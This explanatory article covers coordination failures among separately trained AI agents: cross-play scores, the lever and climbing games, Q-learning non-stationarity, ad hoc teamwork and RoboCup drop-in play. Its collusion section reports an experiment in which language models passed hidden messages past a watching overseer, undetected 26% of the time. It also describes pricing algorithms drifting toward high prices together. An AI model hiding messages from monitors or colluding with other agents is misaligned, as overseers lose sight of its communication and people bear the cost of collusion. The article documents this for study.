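# Failures when independently trained agents first share an environment

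## What can go wrong when separately trained agents first meet

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Examples include a driving program and a language model that books restaurants for its user. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far. A programmer may write that rule by hand, but it now usually comes from training. Agents share an environment when they act in the same place, such as a road, a market or a folder of computer files, and what one does changes what the others face.

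Agents are independently trained if their policies came from separate training runs or separate developers and they never practiced together. Such agents may each do their own job well and still fail together. In October 2026, a Chinese technology outlet described how robotaxis from Zoox, Waymo and Tesla, each running its own company's software, blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas (快科技, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, 2026). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact.

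### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play began as a training method in which one learning program controls every player in a game and improves them all together. The term also covers testing, so an agent's self-play score is what it earns with copies of itself or with partners from its own training run. Cross-play puts together agents from different runs or developers. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, recommended cross-play as an easy check, arguing that if agents from separate runs of one training method cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work with agents trained by other methods, let alone with people.

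For two agents the score has a simple formula, which Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, define as an average over both ways of assigning the roles. Take a task with two roles, such as moving first and moving second in a card game. Training run 1 yields a policy $a_1$ for the first role and a policy $b_1$ for the second, and run 2 yields $a_2$ and $b_2$; the letter marks the role, the number the run. Write $J$ for the expected return, which is the total reward that a pair collects, averaged over the luck of the game. The self-play score of run 1 is then $J(a_1, b_1)$, and the cross-play score of the two runs is

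$$XP(1, 2) = \frac{J(a_1, b_2) + J(a_2, b_1)}{2}.$$

The first term has the agent from run 1 in the first role and the agent from run 2 in the second, and the other term swaps them. The score averages both terms because an agent may work well with an unfamiliar partner when it leads but badly when it follows. A pair that earns 0.8 in one arrangement and 0.2 in the other has a cross-play score of 0.5.

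Muglich and colleagues illustrate the formula with two chess players greeting each other. The reward is 1 if both offer a handshake or both offer a fist bump, and −1 if their greetings differ. A team that always shakes hands has a self-play score of 1, and so does a team that always bumps fists. If the two teams swap partners, both terms of the formula are −1, so the cross-play score is also −1. Like driving on the left, each greeting is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if everyone uses the same one.

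### The lever game

Hu and colleagues make the same point with a game in which the players can avoid the failure. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1.0, matching on the tenth earns 0.9, and failing to match earns nothing. The nine levers are unlabeled, so nothing in the game's description distinguishes one from another.

Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine levers worth 1.0, since the other is worth only 0.9. Which one they settle on depends on accidents such as the random numbers at the start of training. From then on they match every time, so their self-play score is 1.0, the best possible. If one of them is then paired with an agent from another run, which settled on one of the nine just as arbitrarily, the chance that both pull the same lever is one in nine. The average score across such pairs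 is therefore 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11. Because neither policy varies, a given pair scores either 1.0 on every attempt or 0 on every attempt, and eight pairs in nine score 0.

Suppose instead that both designers foresee the problem and build agents that pull the odd lever. The agents then always match, even though they have never met, and earn 0.9, roughly eight times the earlier 0.11. Ordinary self-play would never produce such an agent, because within a single training run the odd lever is a worse choice. Hu and colleagues turned the designers' reasoning into a training method called other-play. But pulling the odd lever helps only if the other designer has reasoned the same way. With a partner trained by ordinary self-play, an agent that pulls it earns nothing, which is worse than 0.11.

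A perfect self-play score does not predict how an agent will do in a first meeting. Two agents that each score 1.0 in self-play will succeed together if both choose the third lever, but will fail if one chooses the third and the other the seventh. The score does not record which lever an agent chooses. Ranking agents by self-play score can even mislead, since it puts the odd-lever agent last.

Self-play became known for its success in chess, Go and poker, where this problem rarely arises. Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Its designer therefore doesn't need to know who the opponent will be. Cooperative tasks offer no such guarantee, and they often have many good solutions that are incompatible with each other.

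The lever game is a deliberately harsh case, however, because Hu and colleagues remove the shared context that can help agents coordinate. Two people who have lost each other in New York have some hope of choosing the same meeting place because they both know which places are famous. Game theorists call such obvious choices focal points. Drivers have traffic laws and painted lines to help them coordinate. A real encounter resembles the lever game only to the extent that the agents lack shared context or don't use it.

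### Miscoordination, conflict and interference

This kind of failure, in which both agents want the same result but choose incompatible actions, is called miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues use the term only for agents with the same preferences over outcomes. That excludes two agents that each want a prize only one can win, because each prefers a different outcome.

In their own experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on different rules of the road. One learned to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, following US practice, and the other by moving left, which the experimenters took to be the Indian convention. A vision model described each traffic scene in words, and the two tuned models then chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for the untuned models. Because the experimenters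 built the conflict into the training, the result doesn't show how often real agents will have incompatible conventions, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. The result does show that the extra training made each model follow a workable rule more faithfully but made the pair far worse at clearing a path.

Communication would often be enough to prevent miscoordination. One agent can announce what it is about to do and the other can adjust, and neither has a reason to lie. Miscoordination remains a risk when the agents have no time or no channel for an announcement, or when neither has detected a need to coordinate.

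Conflict is harder to resolve through communication because the agents have different goals. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly opposed goals that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for another. In their example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if every assistant in town does the same, the booking systems will show no free tables while the dining rooms stand half empty, and most users will be worse off than if each assistant had booked once. A shared convention about how to book would not remove the incentive to make extra reservations.

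The restaurant example is hypothetical, but researchers have measured something close to it. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a common pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues expect general progress in AI to reduce miscoordination but not conflict, which more capable agents may well make worse.

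Interference happens when one agent unintentionally breaks another's task by changing their shared environment. It can happen even when the agents' conventions and goals don't conflict. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a Waymo that turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi, stuck between it and a second Waymo while the Cybercab's screen still displayed "Arriving soon". A human driver in the wrong lane could have boxed the Cybercab in too, so the incident doesn't prove that separate training was to blame. It does show that a fault in one company's system can stop another company's vehicle that has done nothing wrong. Testing the Cybercab only with other Cybercabs would not have revealed that fault.

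These categories overlap. When two autonomous cars meet at a narrow gap, both need to avoid a crash, but each also benefits from going first. Hammond and colleagues treat two autonomous vehicles on one road as having practically the same goal, because a collision is far worse than a small delay. That seems right for a near miss, but less obviously right for a standoff, where nobody is in danger and the only harm is the delay.

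### Where collusion fits

Hammond and colleagues divide failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, with no separate category for interference. They sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals overlap. When people want cooperation and the agents fail to cooperate, the failure is miscoordination if their goals are the same and conflict if their goals differ. When people want competition, as between sellers in a market, cooperation is itself the failure, and it is called collusion. Interference does not fit this scheme because it need not depend on the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues discuss failures that stem from incompetence or vulnerability under risk factors.

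Collusion seldom occurs when agents first meet, because it requires them to coordinate, which is difficult for agents that haven't interacted before. The best-known cases take time to develop. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues describe a study that found adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across markets with more than one seller. The algorithms probably adjusted to one another's prices until high prices became profitable.

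Agents with a common origin may be an exception, because what they have in common might let them collude at a first encounter. In another experiment, language models with no training for the task passed hidden messages to each other while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-4 did this undetected 26% of the time, and the success rate rose markedly when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

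### Copies, and agents that go on learning

Common origin matters for the other failures too. Copies of one system bring the same conventions to every encounter, and in the lever game two copies from one run always match, but that doesn't make copies safe together. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two of them appeared to have hit each other, and the third, coming the other way, had stopped, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*. A shared rule can cause trouble when the agents need to do different things. For example, two cars will both stay stopped if each follows a rule to wait until the other moves.

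A failure between two companies' agents is not by itself evidence that separate training caused it. Testing each agent with copies of itself in the same situation would help identify the cause. If the copies do no better, the situation is hard or the agent is poor. If they succeed easily, a mismatch between the two companies' agents becomes the more likely cause.

It also matters whether the agents can change after they meet. An agent is frozen at deployment if its policy stays fixed after training. Zero-shot coordination, the problem Hu and colleagues study, involves frozen agents. The goal is to find a training method whose separately trained agents coordinate at their first meeting, without further updates. In the older problem of ad hoc teamwork, the goal is to build one agent that cooperates well with unfamiliar partners without prior agreement. Researchers usually let that agent learn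 about its teammates during the interaction.

A frozen policy can still respond to a partner, because a policy takes in everything the agent has observed so far. For example, it may contain the instruction "after a miss, pull the lever your partner just pulled". The agent can revise that instruction only if it goes on learning.

In a repeated game where two agents try to pull the same lever and each can see what the other pulled, two strangers can coordinate if only one of them copies the other's last choice. Suppose the first agent always pulls the third lever and the second starts on the seventh. After one miss, the second agent switches to the third lever, and they match from then on. If both agents copy, the first moves to the seventh lever as the second moves to the third, and they keep swapping and missing for the rest of the game. Each adapts correctly to its partner's last choice,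 but the partner has already changed it. Learning agents face the same difficulty whenever the agents around them are also learning.

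## Learning beside other learners, 1993 to 2012

Some of the earliest evidence about this difficulty comes from simulations of hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a small grid. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) compared hunters that learned independently with hunters that shared information. All the hunters used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favors the actions that have earned the most reward. A capture earned a reward, and every other move brought a small penalty. An independent hunter could detect only the closest prey in the cells around it.

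When one hunter could catch prey alone, hunters that pooled their policies or shared a record of each successful hunt improved faster than independent hunters but reached the same final performance.

In joint hunts, a capture required two hunters, each in the prey's cell or next to it. With two hunters and two prey, each independent hunter tended to head straight for a prey. If both chose the same one, they caught it, but otherwise both received the penalty. Over 10,000 hunts, their average settled between 100 and 150 steps per capture, with noticeable swings. Tan then let each hunter see where its partner was. These hunters started slowly because they had many more situations to learn about, but they overtook the independent ones and got below 100 steps. Hunters that also shared what they saw did better still.

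The gap remained even with only one prey, when the hunters could not choose different targets. Tan inferred that hunters who see each other learn to close in from complementary positions, though the specific patterns were hard to analyze.

Tan's remedy let an agent see its partner, but the partner was still learning. The experiment therefore measures how much an agent loses by not seeing its partner, without isolating the effect of the partner's continual changes.

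### Non-stationarity, step by step

Tan's hunters used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation. The entry $Q(s,u)$ estimates the total reward an agent can expect after taking action $u$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. After each move the agent corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,u) \leftarrow Q(s,u) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{v} Q(s',v) - Q(s,u)\right]$$

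Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the state that followed. The term with the maximum is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from $s'$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks that estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves toward the sum of the reward and this discounted estimate. If the entry is 5, the sum is 15 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the entry becomes 6.

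*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a single agent uses this procedure in a world with fixed rules, the table is guaranteed to converge to the optimal values if it has a separate entry for each state and action and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The learning rate must also shrink, but not too fast.

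Now add a second agent. The reward and the next state depend on both agents' actions, so write them as $R(s,u_1,u_2)$ and $T(s' \mid s,u_1,u_2)$, where $T$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. Agent 1's table has no place for $u_2$. What agent 1 experiences is an average over whatever agent 2 happens to do. If agent 2's policy picks $u_2$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_2(u_2 \mid s)$, agent 1 in effect faces

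$$\bar{R}_1(s,u_1) = \sum_{u_2} \pi_2(u_2 \mid s)\, R(s,u_1,u_2)$$

$$\bar{T}_1(s' \mid s,u_1) = \sum_{u_2} \pi_2(u_2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,u_1,u_2)$$

While $\pi_2$ stays fixed, so do both averages. Agent 1 then has an ordinary single-agent problem, and the guarantee holds. If agent 2 is learning, $\pi_2$ changes and both averages drift, even though the rules $R$ and $T$ do not change. This drift, called non-stationarity, affects the update in two places. The reward $r$ now reflects a different average than the old entry does, and the maximum uses entries that agent 1 learned beside an earlier version of agent 2. Agent 1's corrections also change its own behavior, which shifts the averages that agent 2 is trying to learn.

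The Q-values are no longer guaranteed to converge while the partner keeps changing, because the table has no single set of true values to approach.

### Learning may settle anyway

Learning can still settle when nothing guarantees that it will. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) looked for conditions under which this happens. They compared two kinds of learner in repeated games with a single state, where both agents receive the same payoff. An independent learner updates values for its own actions and ignores its partner. A joint-action learner observes its partner's actions, learns a value for every combination of actions, and uses the partner's past choices to predict the next one.

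In the simplest game, each agent has two actions, and matching actions earn a reward of 10 while mismatched actions earn 0. Independent learners quickly learned to match. Joint-action learners did only slightly better, despite having much more information. To choose an action, a joint-action learner must average the values of the action combinations, weighted by its predicted probability of each partner action. The result is close to the value an independent learner estimates from experience.

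About half of the independent pairs settled on one match and half on the other. Claus and Boutilier had no reason to swap partners between pairs, but if they had, agents from separate runs would have mismatched about half the time. Their average cross-play score would have been 5, compared with 10 in self-play.

Claus and Boutilier also stated a theorem that, in such games, both kinds of learner will almost surely end up playing an equilibrium, a combination of actions from which neither agent can gain by changing its own action alone. The main extra condition is that exploration, or trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, must continue but become ever rarer, so that each agent's behavior eventually settles. A lone Q-learner can explore in any way, as long as it keeps trying everything. The theorem is also weaker than the single-agent guarantee. The equilibrium need not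 be the best one, and in complicated games the agents may take impractically long to reach it.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier used what they called the climbing game to show how agents miss the best outcome. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the matching cell of the table. The table follows the version in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012).

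| | Agent 2 plays *a* | Agent 2 plays *b* | Agent 2 plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays *a* | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays *b* | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays *c* | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both play *a*. But early in training agent 2 knows nothing and picks each action a third of the time, so agent 1's average payoffs are:

- *a*: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- *b*: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
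- *c*: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

Agent 1's part of the best joint action looks like its worst choice because the −30 outweighs the 11 in the average. Agent 2's averages, taken down the columns, are −6.33 for *a*, −7.67 for *b* and 3.67 for *c*. Both agents therefore drift toward *c*, where they earn 5.

They then get partway to the reward of 11. While agent 2 plays *c*, agent 1 learns that *b* yields 6. Once agent 1 plays *b*, agent 2 learns that *b* yields 7. They stop at 7 because reaching 11 would require both to switch to *a* at the same moment, and if only one switches, both receive −30.

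If agent 2 plays *a* with probability $p$ and splits the rest evenly between *b* and *c*, agent 1's expected reward is $26p - 15$ from *a* and $2.5(1-p)$ from *c*. Action *a* is therefore better than *c* only when $p$ exceeds about 0.61. Agent 2 will not play *a* that often until it has similar confidence in agent 1. Joint-action learners have the same problem, since they learn the reward of 11 but multiply it by a low estimated probability that the partner will play *a*.

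Later researchers, including Dam (2022) in a Delft thesis, call this trap relative overgeneralization. Matignon and colleagues measured how often ordinary Q-learning falls into it. Even with exploration tuned for the game, independent learners found the best joint action in only 16% of 500 trials.

### Five coordination problems

Matignon and colleagues separated the several difficulties that the climbing game combines. Their catalogue covers independent learners that always receive the same reward, so none of the difficulties in it come from conflicting interests.

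| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-selection | Several joint actions are equally good, but mixing them is not | Both playing *a* pays 10 and both playing *c* pays 10, but one of each brings a penalty |
| Non-stationarity | An action's value changes because the partner has changed its policy | In the climbing game, agent 1's *b* pays 6 until agent 2 moves from *c* to *b*, and then pays 7 |
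| Stochasticity | An agent cannot tell random payoffs from changes in its partner | Both playing *b* pays 14 or 0 at random, and a 0 looks like a partner's mistake |
| Alter-exploration | One agent's experiments disturb what another has learned | A partner settled on *a* tries *b* once, and the −30 drives the other agent away from *a* |
| Shadowed equilibrium | A good joint action is so costly to miss that a safer one hides it | The climbing game's 11 loses out to the safe 5 |

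The lever game poses the problem of Pareto-selection. The name comes from "Pareto-optimal", which describes an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off.

Alter-exploration grows with the number of agents. If each of $n$ agents experiments with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one is experimenting at a given moment is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When $\varepsilon$ is 5%, this is about 10% for two agents and 40% for ten.

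The problems also make each other worse. Matignon and colleagues built a game for two to five agents that penalizes failed coordination. With fixed payoffs, ordinary Q-learning found a best joint action in every trial at every group size. With random payoffs, it succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents but in only 6% with four.

Success also depended heavily on the exploration schedule. In a two-agent game with a penalty of −100 for mixing *a* and *c*, changing only how quickly exploration faded moved the success rate between 0% and 96.6%. Matignon and colleagues chose such settings largely by trial and error, so their best figures reflect Q-learning carefully tuned for a known game.

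One remedy, distributed Q-learning, makes the agents optimistic. Each agent remembers the best result each action has produced and ignores worse ones, on the assumption that they came from its partner's experimenting. In the climbing game, each agent then rates *a* at 11, and all 500 trials reached the best joint action. The method does badly when payoffs are random. When both agents playing *b* yields 14 half the time and 0 otherwise, each agent rates *b* at 14 although the average is 7, and the success rate fell to 7%. Hysteretic Q-learning, a milder version that learns quickly from good results and slowly from bad ones, succeeded in 100% of trials with fixed payoffs and 82% in this partly random game, but 0% when every payoff was random.

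### Frozen agents have a different problem

All these agents learned together. Their partners changed, but each agent kept collecting data on the partner it had. By contrast, if separate companies train two agents and freeze them before they meet, neither policy changes afterward, so neither agent makes the other's environment non-stationary. They may still fail, because each agent's training data describe a partner other than the one it now has.

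Suppose one training run of the climbing game ends with both agents playing *a*, and another ends with both playing *b*. The self-play scores are 11 and 7. If an agent from one run then plays with an agent from the other, one chooses *a* and the other *b*, so the cross-play score is −30 in both possible pairings. Both runs had reached an equilibrium, so the convergence that Claus and Boutilier describe does not prevent this failure.

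A method that helps agents learn together can make a first meeting with a new partner worse. If an optimistic learner that has settled on *a* is paired with a frozen partner that always plays *b*, and it continues to learn, its update rule ignores every −30, so it keeps *a* as its preferred action indefinitely. Its optimism was reasonable in training because its partner was also searching for the 11.

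### Where independent learning now works

Independent learning has done better since 2012 than these small games might suggest. A common modern form is independent PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO improves a policy in small steps, keeping each new policy close to the current one. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) defines the independent version as one in which each agent does this using only its own observations and rewards.

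Ignoring the partner can even help. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, returned to Tan's hunt with two predators and two prey that also learned. They compared independent Q-learning with a central version that keeps one table for a whole team. After 200,000 training episodes on each of two grids, the central version was worse in both roles. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to capture the prey, and its prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps. One likely reason is that a team of two has 25 joint actions to learn about in each state, while a single agent has five.

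That success is weak evidence about how the predators would coordinate with unfamiliar partners, because one predator could catch a prey alone. The trained predators often arrived at a capture together, but they seldom gained from hunting as a pair and had barely learned to coordinate even with their own partners.

Atif and colleagues also found an accidental convention among independent Q-learners. When several actions have equal value, the usual code picks the first on the list, which here was a move to the right. On the larger grid, the agents had explored so little that ties were common, and agents sharing the rule tended to move the same way. When Atif and colleagues made the independent learners break ties at random, as the central learners already did, the winning method changed in four of six settings. Two developers who listed the same actions in different orders would give their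 agents different habits, possibly without knowing it.

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for independent learning. In its game, drones chase moving targets and observers help the drones see them. Agents trained with independent PPO averaged a reward of 125 with their usual teammates. When LeRoy and Kolb replaced one team member in each episode with an agent trained by a different algorithm, the average was 129. They suggest that a constantly changing partner keeps an agent from relying on any one partner's habits, which makes non-stationarity useful in training.

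The idea is plausible, but the test was undemanding. Only one team member was new, and the standard deviation of the rewards was larger than their average, which makes a moderate loss hard to detect. An observer that spots a target also helps a nearby drone regardless of the training algorithm, so the game may need few arbitrary conventions. LeRoy and Kolb cite work on other games in which agents' success rate fell from 100% with their training partners to 0% with new ones.

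Independent training can also fail among familiar partners. In *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026), PPO failed to train when each vehicle learned independently, because the reward was for the whole episode and could not be traced to a particular vehicle's decisions. After the researchers treated the fleet as a single-agent problem and added other aids, PPO produced the best controller they tested.

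### When deployed agents keep learning

Agents that keep updating after deployment face non-stationarity and unfamiliar partners at the same time. Each agent starts with values it learned alongside a different partner, and its new partner's policy is changing while it tries to learn about that partner.

If only one of the two agents updates, the problem is fairly mild. In the climbing game, an agent that arrives playing *a* and is paired with a partner frozen on *b* can learn to play *b* and earn 7. An agent that arrives playing *b* and is paired with a partner frozen on *a* can learn to play *a* and earn 11. The frozen partner restores the conditions for ordinary Q-learning, although the learner receives −30 each time it repeats its old action.

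If both agents update, each switching to the best reply to the other's last action, they keep swapping actions and never match, like the two copying agents in the repeated lever game. Here, each miss has a payoff of −30.

Random exploration can break such a cycle, but a deployed agent may explore little because developers have good reason to limit experiments in a product that people depend on. Claus and Boutilier point out that agents take longer to leave an entrenched pattern as exploration fades. They found a similar inertia in joint-action learners, which need much contrary experience before they abandon a forecast based on a long record. Forecasts based only on recent play looked promising in early experiments.

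Freezing one agent's learning avoids mutual adjustment, but a partner or rival that still learns can adapt to its fixed behavior. Atif and colleagues trained new prey for 100,000 episodes against frozen predators. On the smaller grid, when agents had unlimited stamina, the new prey survived 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the prey that had learned alongside those predators. There are other risks when agents with conflicting goals learn together. For example, pricing algorithms can reach high prices by adjusting to one another.

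An agent can cause this instability without learning continuously. If a company freezes its agent's policy between monthly releases, the environment of that agent's partners changes once a month. Another company's agent can learn what to expect between releases, but some of that knowledge may be wrong after the next one. A cross-play score measured with the old version may also no longer describe the pair.

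## Adapting to unfamiliar teammates, from 2005

Tan's hunters and the Q-learners in the climbing game had many rounds to get used to each other, but an agent that joins somebody else's team gets no such practice. In *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, Bowling and McCracken (2005) observed that the usual methods for coordinating a team assume that its members were developed together. They asked what an agent should do when it joins unfamiliar teammates who have their own skills, strategies and ways of coordinating.

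Bowling and McCracken's experiments used simulated robot soccer, where a team can work from a playbook, a set of plays that assign each robot a role. According to *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014), the newcomer's playbook differed from its teammates'. The teammates implicitly gave it a role and then reacted to it as they would to any other member. The newcomer learned over hundreds of games which plays worked best, and it predicted which roles its teammates would take. Bowling and McCracken reported encouraging success, but a robot that meets its partners only once may have a few minutes to adapt rather than hundreds of games.

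### Ad hoc teamwork and a way to measure it

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) named ad hoc teamwork and posed it as a challenge to the field, limited to tasks to which every teammate can contribute. In their example, a cyclist falls in a foreign park and several strangers rush over to help. The strangers must quickly decide who calls an ambulance and who gives first aid, without knowing who has a phone or medical training. Stone and colleagues expected robots and programs to face the same situation once they stayed in use for so long that nobody could easily change them.

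*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions. The agents have had no chance to agree on roles or train together, the newcomer cannot change its teammates' policies, and all of them share an objective. Some teammates may also have private aims, as long as these don't conflict with the shared objective. The definition therefore excludes assistants that compete for restaurant tables.

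Stone and colleagues also specified how to compare two candidates, $a_0$ and $a_1$. The tester needs a range of tasks, a numerical score for each attempt and a pool of competent agents. An agent counts as competent if, for every task, it belongs to some team from the pool whose expected score reaches a set minimum. The tester then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw from the pool a team of at least two agents whose expected score reaches the minimum.
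3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put $a_0$ in the gap, run the task and add the score to $a_0$'s total.
5. Put $a_1$ in the same gap, run the same task and add the score to $a_1$'s total.

The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for those tasks and that pool. Both candidates take the same place on each team, so a lucky draw of teammates helps them equally. The candidates may know the tasks and the pool in advance, but they don't know which agents they have joined.

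Changing the pool of teammates can reverse the result. Suppose every agent in the pool for a repeated lever game always pulls the third lever. A candidate that also always pulls the third lever will beat one that watches its partner and copies it, because the copier will probably miss the first time. If the pool also contains many agents that pull other levers, the copier wins.

### Guessing the partner's type

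Stone and colleagues compared a good ad hoc agent to a toolbox, with one tool for each class of teammate and a method for telling which class is present. In the most common approach, as Mirsky and colleagues describe it, the designer gives the agent a list of types. Each type is a complete policy that assigns a probability to every action a partner might take next. The agent assumes its new partner follows one of these policies and starts with a probability for each, often the same for all.

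After every action it observes, the agent updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Write $P(k)$ for the current probability of type $k$, and $\pi_k(u)$ for the probability that a partner of type $k$ would take action $u$ in the present situation. Once the partner has taken action $u$, the new probability is

$$P(k \mid u) = \frac{P(k)\,\pi_k(u)}{\sum_j P(j)\,\pi_j(u)}$$

The numerator is large if type $k$ was already likely and would often have acted this way. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent then chooses the action with the best expected result, weighting each type by its probability.

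Suppose two soccer robots stand equally far from a loose ball. The team scores 1 if exactly one goes for it, 0 if both wait, and −2 if both go and collide. The newcomer's list has two types of partner: a chaser, which goes for a loose ball 80% of the time, and a holder, which does so 20% of the time. If the partner will go with probability $q$, the newcomer's expected score is $(1-q) - 2q = 1 - 3q$ if it goes and $q$ if it waits, so going is better only when $q$ is below 0.25.

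| What the newcomer has seen | Probability of chaser | Chance partner goes next | Value of going | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partner waited once | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Partner waited twice | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

In the second row, the 0.20 probability that the partner is a chaser comes from (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). The newcomer should still wait, because a one-in-five chance of a chaser makes a collision too likely. If it knew the partner was a holder, it should go, since going would be worth 0.4 and waiting only 0.2. Going becomes the better choice only after a second wait, and by then the team has missed two balls.

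This calculation looks only one ball ahead. Many systems use Monte Carlo tree search to look further. They simulate many possible continuations, drawing the partner's moves from the types, and choose the action that does best on average.

### Learning the types from past teammates

A hand-written list contains only the partners its author thought of. PLASTIC, which Samuel Barrett, Peter Stone and others developed, builds the list from experience instead. Barrett's *Making Friends on the Fly* describes two versions. PLASTIC-Model uses models of how teammates behave, while PLASTIC-Policy learns a policy for playing with each past team and reuses these policies with new teams.

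Barrett and Stone, in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (2015), tested PLASTIC-Policy on half field offense, a simulated soccer task in which attackers try to score in one half of the field. The game has too many possible situations for a simple table of action probabilities. As Mirsky and colleagues explain, the agent instead searches its records of each past team for the moment most like the one just seen and looks up what happened next. The closer that outcome is to what the new team did, the higher the probability the agent assigns to that past team being a good match. For example, if a winger has just run forward, a past team whose winger ran forward from a similar position gains probability over one whose winger dropped back.

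The agent then acts by choosing one of its learned policies. This avoids a long search during play and works in large or continuous environments, where tree search may work poorly. But in the loose-ball example, an agent that chose its policy for the likelier type after a single wait would have gone for the ball too soon. A policy learned for a whole team also fits poorly when the new team mixes members of several old ones. Models of individual teammates work better in that case.

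To test a learned model fairly, researchers need partners that somebody else wrote. Barrett, Stone and colleagues (2013) paired their agent with more than 40 unknown teams, whose developers had not planned for ad hoc teamwork, and gave it no expert knowledge about them. They called this the first such evaluation.

### Pick-up soccer at RoboCup

Stone and colleagues had also suggested that robots from different laboratories play pick-up games at RoboCup, the annual robot soccer championship. Three of its leagues held the first "drop-in" challenges in 2013. In the Standard Platform League, every team uses the same humanoid robot, the Nao, so teams differ only in their software. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) covers 56 entries from 30 organizations between 2013 and 2015.

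Games were five a side, and from 2014 all ten robots were meant to come from different teams. Organizers announced the lineups half an hour to several hours before a match and told teams not to coordinate in advance. No robot had an assigned role, so the first to enter its own penalty area received the goalkeeper's privileges. Robots could broadcast their position, the ball's position and other facts in a standard format. In 2015, organizers kept a robot off the field until it was sending valid messages.

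Each player's score combined match results with marks from human judges, since goals depend heavily on a player's teammates and kicking skill. In 2014, a judge could award 1 to 4 points for a well-chosen pass and deduct 2 for pushing a teammate. In 2015, a win was worth 2 points and a draw 1, and the judges' marks counted twice as much as results. The judges' ranking correlated only weakly with the goal-difference ranking in 2014 (0.36). Genter and colleagues took this to mean that judges were measuring a separate quality. But they also reported that judges were often confused about when to give points, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

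| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 6 | 23 | 27 |
| Games | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Drop-in winner | B-Human | B-Human | HTWK |
| Main champion's place in the drop-in event | 1st | 9th | 9th |
| Correlation between drop-in and main rankings | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Five best drop-in players against the main champion | No game | Lost 4–2 | Lost 5–0 |

The University of New South Wales won the main event in both 2014 and 2015 but came ninth among drop-in players. That doesn't prove its robot was a poor teammate, because in 2014 judges gave it the second-highest marks, and its low rank came from the results of just six games.

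The simulation leagues could settle such doubts by replaying their challenges. MacAlpine and colleagues ran 4,200 games covering every combination of the nine entrants in the 2D league. The team that had finished last after the original seven games now came third. WrightEagle, the winner of the main 2D tournament, came last, and the mixed teams it joined lost by an average of 6.2 goals. Playing as a full team, WrightEagle had beaten the University of Texas team, UT Austin Villa, by an average of 6.5 goals. WrightEagle was an exception, since most other good teams made fairly good drop-in players, but the number of games rules out bad luck as the reason it came last.

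### What made a good drop-in player

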